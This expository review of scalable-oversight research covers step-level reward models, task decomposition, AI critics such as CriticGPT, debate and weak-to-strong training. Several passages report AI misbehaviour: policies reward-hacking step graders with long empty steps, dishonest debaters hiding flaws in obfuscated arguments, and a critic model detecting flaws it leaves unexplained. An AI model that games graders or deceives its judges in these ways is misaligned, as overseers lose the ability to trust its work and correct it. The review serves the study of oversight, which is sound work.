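If a reward model trained on individual steps gives four steps probabilities of 98%, 97%, 40% and 90% of being correct, the solution scores 34%, the product of the four, and the third step is the obvious place to look for the mistake. A reward model trained on outcomes has to infer which step was wrong. It also learns to give high scores to bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

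When picking one solution out of many for each of 500 competition problems, the step grader was right 78.2% of the time. On recent examination questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome grader and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models that all trained on the same ones, using the large step grader in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels still did better.

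The researchers also reduced the number of labels needed by choosing which solutions to label. People mostly saw solutions that the current grader rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the grader had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation, this reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of 2.6. The method requires the correct final answers, and the labellers saw them too, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would grade steps towards an answer that nobody knows.

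### What became of step labels

Labelling 800,000 steps by hand is expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to avoid it. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains the usual method, in which a model starts from a given step in a solution and finishes it several times. The share of attempts that reach the correct answer becomes the label for that step. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) used eight attempts per step, so a step gets a label of 0.75 if six attempts succeed.

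This number is an imperfect measure of whether a step is correct. It can be high after a wrong step, because the model may recover, and low after a correct step that comes just before the hardest part of the problem. Yang and colleagues report that automatic step labels can be worse than judgements by people or language models, but that keeping only the labels on which different methods agree makes them more reliable. The method also needs the final answer, so it saves labour only on problems whose results a program could already check. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to train step graders without step labels or final answers.

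Step graders have worked less well as a reward for training, because a policy can learn to exploit the grader it trains against. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only to choose between finished solutions. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), step rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards, for example by writing long, empty steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* says that researchers generally consider reward hacking inevitable when step scores are the only reward, although its own grader resisted hacking better than a supervised one. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) found the same problem in models that operate phone apps, and rewards them for reaching milestones that can be verified objectively.

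Step-by-step grading of finished work is now applied to harder material. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has a model split a proof into the smallest possible deductions and mark each one as verified, open or flawed. The model must demonstrate the specific error to mark a step as flawed, and it leaves a step open if it can't settle it. This method doesn't require a known answer. But even proofs don't split into fully independent pieces. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test for such graders, counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, so a grader has to track what each step depends on.

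### Splitting a request instead of an answer

People can also use decomposition to say what they want before a model starts work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a website in a sentence or two. A model turns the request into a tree of smaller decisions, such as how visitors log in or what the front page displays. For each decision, the user picks or ranks options, or replies "don't care" or "don't know". The model revises the rest of the tree after each set of answers, and at the end it writes a detailed specification.

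To score a specification, Zhou and colleagues began with detailed requirements based on a real website and counted how many of them it met. These are the average scores over 37 cases:

| Model that wrote the specification | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

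The tree had the best score with all three models, but how much it helped varied a great deal. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of 54%, compares the tree with ordinary conversation for Gemini, where conversation did unusually badly. The gain over Gemini's own coding tool was 19%. For Claude, the gain over the coding tool was under 4%.

A language model given the full requirements simulated the users in these tests. Real users often haven't decided what they want, which is much of the difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also hired one non-expert to work through 10 cases, and the specifications improved as that person answered more questions.

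They then used the users' replies as a training signal for the model that asks the questions, with a penalty for each "don't care". This raised the average score from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding a reward based on the true requirements raised it to 0.559. The penalty requires no extra data, but it alone improves the score very little. Zhou and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding could spread through later questions and lead to a stable but wrong result.

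### When small errors add up

Suppose an answer needs three parts, each part is right 95% of the time, and one wrong part spoils the whole. If the errors are independent, all three parts are right 0.95³, or 86%, of the time. Longer chains need far more reliable parts:

| Accuracy of each part | 3 parts | 10 parts | 50 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

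The book summaries show this effect. Ratings for whole books were clearly lower than ratings for any of the separate tasks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulated up the tree. Training on the entire tree was also no better than training on its first branch, which contained about a dozen passages and one summary of their summaries. In the 2018 toy tasks, the team's answers at each level were slightly less accurate than X's answers one level below.

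Checks can keep errors from accumulating. For the shortest-path task, Christiano and colleagues had H get two candidates from X for the first point on the route, test whether each was next to the start, and keep the one closer to the goal. H could then discard a bad answer instead of building on it.

Voting is another kind of check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied it to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The system treated each move as a separate task and sampled answers for it until one had enough votes. It finished the puzzle without a mistake.

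If each answer were wrong one time in a thousand, a run without voting would contain about 1,000 errors. If the first move to get three votes were chosen instead, a wrong move would win only about once in 100 million moves, provided errors were independent. A few moves needed many more votes than independent errors would explain, which suggests that the model tended to repeat the same mistake on them. The puzzle is an ideal case, because the way to split it is known in advance and every move is either right or wrong.

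### Putting the pieces back together

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats it as an open question which tasks can be usefully broken into pieces. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that hard-to-supervise tasks are among them.

Some of the pieces will be as hard to judge as the whole task. Suppose people are assessing whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. They have to decide, among other things, how much an experiment on a different, specially built model reveals about the new one. Experts may disagree about this, and splitting the question further doesn't obviously help. If they get it wrong, every conclusion that relies on the experiment is unsound.

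The pieces may also depend on each other in ways that make them hard to combine. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide some evidence that the system is safe. Suppose the odds of safety start out even and each paper doubles them. If the papers are independent, the odds after all ten are 1,024 to 1 (2^10), and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten papers share an assumption about how such systems work, and that there is still a 10% chance that it is false once the results are in. If it is false, the papers are worthless and the chance of safety is back to 50%. The overall chance of safety is then

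$$0.9 \times \frac{1024}{1025} + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.949$$

The risk is about 5%, fifty times the earlier figure, although nobody made a mistake in any of the ten papers. A judge who checks the papers one at a time has no reason to notice the shared assumption. More ordinary tasks have the same problem. For example, forecasts of a bus network's passengers, income and crowding may all use the same estimate of population growth.

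This kind of dependence can make it more likely that every part is right, but it also makes errors harder to detect. If three parts are each right 95% of the time and always fail together, there is a 95% chance that all three are right, compared with 86% if they fail independently. But when they fail, all three agree on the wrong answer, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Checking parts separately may also give people too much confidence in the whole. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), people who worked through an AI system's analysis in small steps felt more confident in their checking. After inspecting every step, one participant felt less need to validate the result. Several complained that they couldn't see what was coming next.

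Splitting a task can be useful even when it is done imperfectly. Christiano and colleagues argue that it only has to help "at all". If ten copies of the model do 10% better together than one copy alone, the model has something to learn from. Teams of people often outperform individuals despite rivalries and conflicting aims, and copies of a model trained only to answer the question should have fewer of these problems. Bowkis and colleagues accept a version of this argument. In their view, splitting is worthwhile as long as people judge each piece more reliably than they would judge the whole, and nobody yet knows how often that is true of AI safety research.

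The reply seems right about a single round, but iterated amplification needs many rounds. In the toy tasks, X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it imitated, so teamwork has to add more accuracy in each round than imitation loses. No outside score confirms that it does. If H counts ten dependent papers as independent evidence, X learns the same overconfidence, and H then relies on X's answers to settle larger questions.

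## AI critics and debate as help for the judge

A person who can't judge a piece of work alone can judge it whole, instead of splitting it up, with help from models. A model can summarize the work or list its flaws, or two models can argue about it. The person's verdict is still the training signal.

### Recursive reward modelling

Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that models trained on easy judgements should help people make harder ones. They called the method recursive reward modelling:

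1. People judge work on a task that they can judge unaided, and RLHF uses their verdicts to train a model, A₁.
2. A₁ helps people judge work on a harder task, and their verdicts train A₂.
3. A₂ helps them judge a still harder task, and so on.

One of their examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Scoring a novel means reading all of it, which is far too slow for training. Helper models could summarise the plot, check the spelling and trace how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs themselves, so they could also judge how well the helpers do them.

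The method is a form of iterated amplification in which the model learns from judgments of its answers instead of imitating example answers, and it has similar weaknesses. Someone has to decide which aspects of a novel need checking, and training may change any neglected aspect in arbitrary ways. Leike and colleagues also left open whether a helper's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next model. They suggested using several helpers at once, or training helpers to look for such mistakes.

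### Sandwiching

These methods are hard to test on the tasks they are meant for, because nobody has the correct answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested a way round this, known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts then assess how well they did.

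Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using known correct answers in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the whole story.

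| | Examination questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assistant closed a little over half of the gap between one unaided person and the experts on the examination questions, and nearly two-thirds of the gap on the story questions. Participants did better than the model alone because they found ways to check its answers. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and searched the text for it. For the examinations, they asked about facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the replies were consistent.

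The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition, and its design probably favored a positive result. In each group of five, Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant who had beaten the model without help, because sandwiching requires people who do worse than the model on their own. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the assistant. A supervisor wouldn't get this feedback on a task without known answers.

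The assistant also raised people's average confidence on the examination questions from 54% to 80%. Even when the four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time. A developer who used those votes as labels would have no obvious reason to doubt them.

### Critics that point out flaws

The participants in that experiment had to work out for themselves how to use a general assistant. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model specifically to point out flaws in summaries. Labellers then looked for as many flaws as they could in each summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight suggestions from the model.

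Labellers helped by an AI critic found about 50% more flaws in summaries. They criticised 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating they gave these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

The critic's long list of suggestions might have led labellers to raise invalid objections. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a hidden flaw and record what it was. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without the critic and 45% with it, still less than half. The summary writers considered 71% of the criticisms valid when labellers had the critic's help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

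Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise improved faster. Saunders and colleagues also examined what the critiques left out, with less encouraging results. They used the same model to choose between answers in two ways. In one, the model gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer had flaws. In the other, it wrote a critique, and a person decided whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was.

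If selecting answers by the model's verdicts gives better results than selecting them by its critiques, the model must be detecting flaws that it doesn't explain. The researchers found this gap, and it didn't clearly shrink as the models grew. This is a mild form of the problem in the diamond thought experiment, where a system's calculations reflect a theft that its reports leave out.

### CriticGPT

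*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code. The researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and these rankings were used to train the reward model. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could tell which critiques had missed it. They agreed with one another less when ranking critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

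Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. Those reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivial points more often than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

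$$r + \lambda h$$

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique objects to, and λ is a setting that favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique has a score of 2.0 and two objections, and another has a score of 1.5 and five objections. If λ is 0.1, the short one wins by 2.2 to 2.0. If λ is 0.3, the long one wins by 3.0 to 2.6. The researchers don't know which setting would give the best training signal, because they would have to run RLHF separately for each one to find out.

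When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results covered about as many real problems as the unedited critiques and included fewer invented ones. Contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they acted mainly as a filter.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it found a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some contractors may have accepted problems it invented. But it suggests that CriticGPT found real errors in data that people had already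 checked. Most of those answers weren't code, even though CriticGPT had trained to criticise only code.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved verdicts. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but pointed out that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. These biases could matter a great deal when many people use the same critic. In the earlier voting example, 101 independent judges were each right 60% of the time, and their majority was right 98% of the time. If they all adopted the verdict of a critic that is right 90% of the time, each judge would be more accurate, but the majority would be right only 90% of the time.

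### When people rely on the help too much

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a related risk that a persuasive explanation may lead people to defer to the AI every time, leaving little point in having a person involved. Later that year, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much this deference depends on the kind of help people get. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), they asked people to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate.

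They also built an AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote of the human raters was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters' vote was right 71.3% of the time. It therefore made sense to send those sentences to people. If s is the share of sentences that people judge, H is their accuracy on them and A′ is the AI's accuracy on the same sentences, the combined accuracy is

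$$A_{\text{combined}} = A_{\text{AI}} + s\,(H - A')$$

Here s is 280/1,918, or 14.6%, which gives 87.7 + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 89.3%. People add only 1.6 percentage points because they judge few sentences and do only moderately better on them.

The researchers then tried nine ways of showing the fact-checker's work to people, each with a separate group of raters. These are some of the results on the 280 uncertain sentences:

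| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Clearly lower than with no help |
| Two full explanations for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it brought no reliable gain overall. Search results and quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy, probably because raters still had to draw their own conclusions. All the raters had read warnings that the help might be misleading, so warnings alone didn't prevent the harm from wrong answers.

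In a further round, raters with the quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. The quotations may not explain the whole increase, because many of these raters could have practiced in earlier rounds. By the last round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and combining their votes with the AI's gave 90.3%. The quotations no longer helped by then. Raters who saw the full output, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, did significantly worse than raters working alone.

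The best kind of help therefore depends on how good the judge already is, and a developer would have to keep testing which kind that is. Such testing was possible here because careful raters had established the correct verdict for each sentence.

### Debate

A single critic may be wrong or may leave something out, and the judge has no easy way to tell. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding an opponent. The game works like this:

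1. Two models receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the debate and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gets a reward at the loser's expense, and both models train on the result.

Training resembles the self-play behind AlphaGo Zero, except that a judge decides the winner instead of the rules of Go. As in RLHF, a reward model could replace the human judge in most debates. After training, a user needs only the answer from step 1, because a model trained against a capable opponent should have learned to give an answer it can defend.

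The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Someone who defends a false answer has to defend every part of the case, while the opponent can attack the weakest part. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have known either point, but can decide once the debaters have raised both.

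The debate follows only one line of argument. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii after hearing about Bali, she would have lost, because Bob had already found something better than her original answer. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, as long as each debater chooses the strongest reply.

In a first experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The programs could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change what a pixel showed. Irving and colleagues consider this constraint essential, because no debate can settle whether a hidden coin shows heads if neither side can reveal it.

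### What a debate can settle in theory

Counting prime numbers shows how a judge could settle a question that would take them far too long to work out alone. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows there are only two in the second half, so he challenges that count.

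Alice divides it again, into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second group. She then claims one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16, and Bob challenges the last pair. To keep her figures consistent, Alice now has to claim that either 15 or 16 is prime. Whichever she chooses, the judge can check that one number and see that she is wrong.

This takes 20 rounds for numbers up to about a million and 30 for numbers up to a billion. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number at the end. If Alice's total is correct, she can give true figures in every round, and Bob has no false half to expose.

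Computer scientists group problems by how much work they need. A limited judge working alone can answer questions in the class called P, for which a reasonably fast method exists. If someone supplies a solution, the same judge can also settle questions in NP, where checking a solution is fast even if finding one isn't. A debate with one statement and one reply lets the judge settle questions of the form

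$$\exists x\, \forall y\;\; H(q, x, y)$$

where q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge's verdict. The formula means that Alice has some statement that wins whatever Bob replies. More rounds add more of these alternating steps. Irving and colleagues proved that with enough rounds and perfect play, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

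The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge applies a fixed rule without error. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, and experiments are needed to show whether people can judge debates reliably.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won the argument about primes because he could always tell which half of Alice's claim was false. A real debater may know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to find the mistake. A dishonest opponent can exploit this by building what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

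Suppose a number with about 600 digits is the product of two large primes. A fast test can prove that it isn't prime without finding either factor. A dishonest debater argues in two steps that it is prime: no factor lies between 2 and some number X, and none lies between X and the square root of the full number. One of these steps must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If they always could, about 1,000 rounds of halving the range would reveal the factor, but nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers of this size on ordinary computers.

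The honest side can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can make the same reply to a long, correct argument. The judge can't easily tell the two cases apart with spot checks. If one step in 1,000 is false and the judge checks 20 at random, there is a 98% chance that all 20 are sound.

When researchers tested debate with people in both roles, dishonest debaters also built arguments of this kind about ordinary physics problems. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, because a person may split a question into pieces that the model can't answer, and the model may then answer some of them wrongly without anyone noticing.

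Theorists have tried to change the rules of debate so that honesty still wins. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher score even with limited computing time. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which deals with obfuscation more directly. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each one is true, and doesn't have to find a flaw in them. Alice is rewarded only if she can show that one of his estimates is too high or too low.

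If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, she can't tell which of Bob's estimates are wrong. Her challenges then do no better than chance, and her expected reward is close to zero. The three researchers proved that Bob can find suitable estimates without vastly more computing power than Alice has.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in Bob's estimates don't change the conclusion much. A long chain of necessary steps isn't stable, because small errors add up along it, as they do when people split a task into many parts.

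Separate pieces of evidence are much more stable. Suppose a conclusion is right whenever most of 11 independent findings are right. If each finding has an 80% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 98.8% chance, and at 79% per finding it still has a 98.5% chance. But the findings must be independent, and a judge could easily be mistaken about that, as the ten safety papers with a shared assumption show. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Where a question has none, the protocol still discourages lying, but an honest debater may be unable to win.

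### Why experiments on debate disagree

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. The results have been uneven. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains from debate when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weaker gains or none when the judge was a weaker model that could see the whole problem.

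The difference in what the judge could see probably explains much of this. When the judge can't see the story, a debater can provide new information by quoting a passage that exposes a false claim. A judge who can see everything already has the information but lacks the skill or patience to use it, so an argument helps only if it makes the answer easier to check.

Comparing debate with consultancy can also exaggerate the value of debate. In some experiments, researchers told the consultant to defend an answer it would not have chosen. This makes consultancy look worse than it would if the consultant could argue for its own answer.

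Elasky and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. Their judges saw the whole task and the proposed answer. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. In consultancy, the same model argued for its solution without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and logic puzzles with known results, so the researchers could tell whether each verdict was right.

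They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. If 75% of the answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 43%. The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from adding debate and the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the answer for itself instead of summarising what the debaters wrote.

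| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

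Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairs, although the first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The gains in the other two were too small to distinguish from chance. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This helps training because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces the reasoning behind it.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was not measurably better than the judge, and judges checked much less after seeing the critic's output. The two conditions held or failed together in every pair, so it isn't clear which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

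The judges in the successful pairs scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdicts directly and got about the same signal. The case for a separate judge depends on the possibility that the critic might be dishonest, and this experiment gave the critic no incentive to be dishonest.

Rebuttals added little in the successful pairs, where judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. This may partly reflect the tasks, since one input that makes a program fail is enough to show that the program is wrong. The long exchange about primes was necessary because the error lay several steps below the original claim. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on debates, so rebuttals might still be useful during training.

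DeepMind's fact-checking study also tested a form of debate, in which raters saw two full explanations for opposite verdicts. This didn't mislead raters when the AI's usual verdict was wrong, but it didn't help them when that verdict was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored the explanations. If so, the study is another case in which the judge didn't use what the debaters provided.

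### How success falls as the gap grows

All these experiments used models that were only somewhat stronger than their judges. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap in ability widens. They had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A player rated 400 points above another is expected to win about ten games in eleven.

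According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, oversight succeeded less often in every game as the overseen model grew stronger. Debate had the highest success rate of the four games for a given gap in strength. The games differ in much more than the form of oversight, so this is only weak evidence that debate is the best method.

Engels and colleagues also considered nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Recursive reward modelling relies on a similar chain. Each smaller step is safer, but more of them are needed. Suppose, for illustration, that oversight succeeds 50% of the time across one large gap and 80% of the time across half of it. Two half-steps then succeed 64% of the time if failures are independent, which is better than one large step. Adding steps helps only while the gain in reliability at each step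 outweighs the extra chances to fail.

### Use in production

AI graders that replace people are common in training, but there is much less evidence that companies use AI to improve human verdicts. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was "no documented case" of leading AI companies using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

OpenAI had announced a step in that direction two years earlier. Its *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. The company said it was "beginning the work" of adding similar models to the process that produces its RLHF labels. The announcement shows a firm intention, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI finished the work or that the work improved a released model, so it is compatible with the later statement. Companies may also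 use such methods without publishing the details.

AI review of AI-written code is already routine inside the companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote roon, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read another's output. About one model generation earlier, people were still reading the code. Here the AI reviewer replaces the human reader, whereas a critic like CriticGPT is meant to help a person read the code better.

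## Training strong models on weak or easy labels

Critics and debate are meant to improve a verdict before a model trains on it. Another approach is to train a strong model on labels that are flawed or cover only easy cases, and rely on the model's existing abilities. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French after training almost entirely in English, which was an early hint that this might work. If a model can already do a task, the labels only have to indicate which task the developers mean, and they may do so even when many of them are wrong.

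### Performance gap recovered

Testing this directly would take a model that knows more than people do and some way of checking its answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. Their procedure, weak-to-strong training, has three steps:

1. A small model trains on correct labels for a task and then labels new examples, mistakes included. These are the weak labels.
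2. A much larger pretrained model, the student, trains on the weak labels.
3. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for what the student could have achieved.

The score for the whole procedure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the same model trained on correct labels 80%, PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling set by the model trained on correct labels scores 1. Because PGR is relative, a high score doesn't mean that the student is accurate. A rise from 60% to 61% also scores 0.5 if the ceiling is 62%.

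Burns and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | An extra loss term for confidence |
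| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training the student on the text of the answers first |

The last task is the one RLHF depends on, and it had the worst results. Preliminary training on text added 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues didn't train a policy against the reward model, so the experiment didn't test how such a model would hold up under over-optimisation.

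The confidence term was the most successful addition. In simplified form, the student's loss on one yes-or-no example becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell(p,\ \text{weak label}) \;+\; \alpha\,\ell(p,\ \text{student's own answer})$$

where p is the probability the student gives to "yes" and α sets how much its own opinion counts. Suppose the student firmly favours "yes" and the weak label is "no". With α at zero, training pushes p towards zero. With α at 0.75, the loss is lowest at p = 0.75, so the student can keep its answer. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students, probably because their own opinions were less worth keeping.

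### Why a student can beat its teacher

Weak labels don't reward the student for being right where its supervisor is wrong. The usual explanation for how it can still be right in those cases is that pretraining has already given it a good internal representation of the task, and that answering correctly is easier to learn than reproducing the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this in the student's internal activations. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those activations. A probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the original pretrained model. After that model had trained on weak labels, a new probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for training the whole model on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier for a linear probe to extract.

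Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that something similar happens in small two-layer networks. Their strong network starts with the search for the relevant feature already narrowed to a subspace of s dimensions within an input of d dimensions. It can then find the feature from about s^(3/2) weakly labeled examples. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that pretraining has already narrowed the search this far, and the experiments use synthetic data, so the paper shows how weak labels could draw out existing knowledge, not that they did so in GPT-4.

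The labels' errors also have to be hard to copy. If a supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern the student can detect, the student can reduce its loss only by learning what the correct labels have in common. But if the supervisor always prefers the longer answer, the student can learn that rule instead. Given unlimited data, plain training would produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

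Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 15%. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors, sometimes before it had seen all the training examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and 5 more on preferences, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate and have well-calibrated confidence, and that the student must not train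 on its labels for too long.

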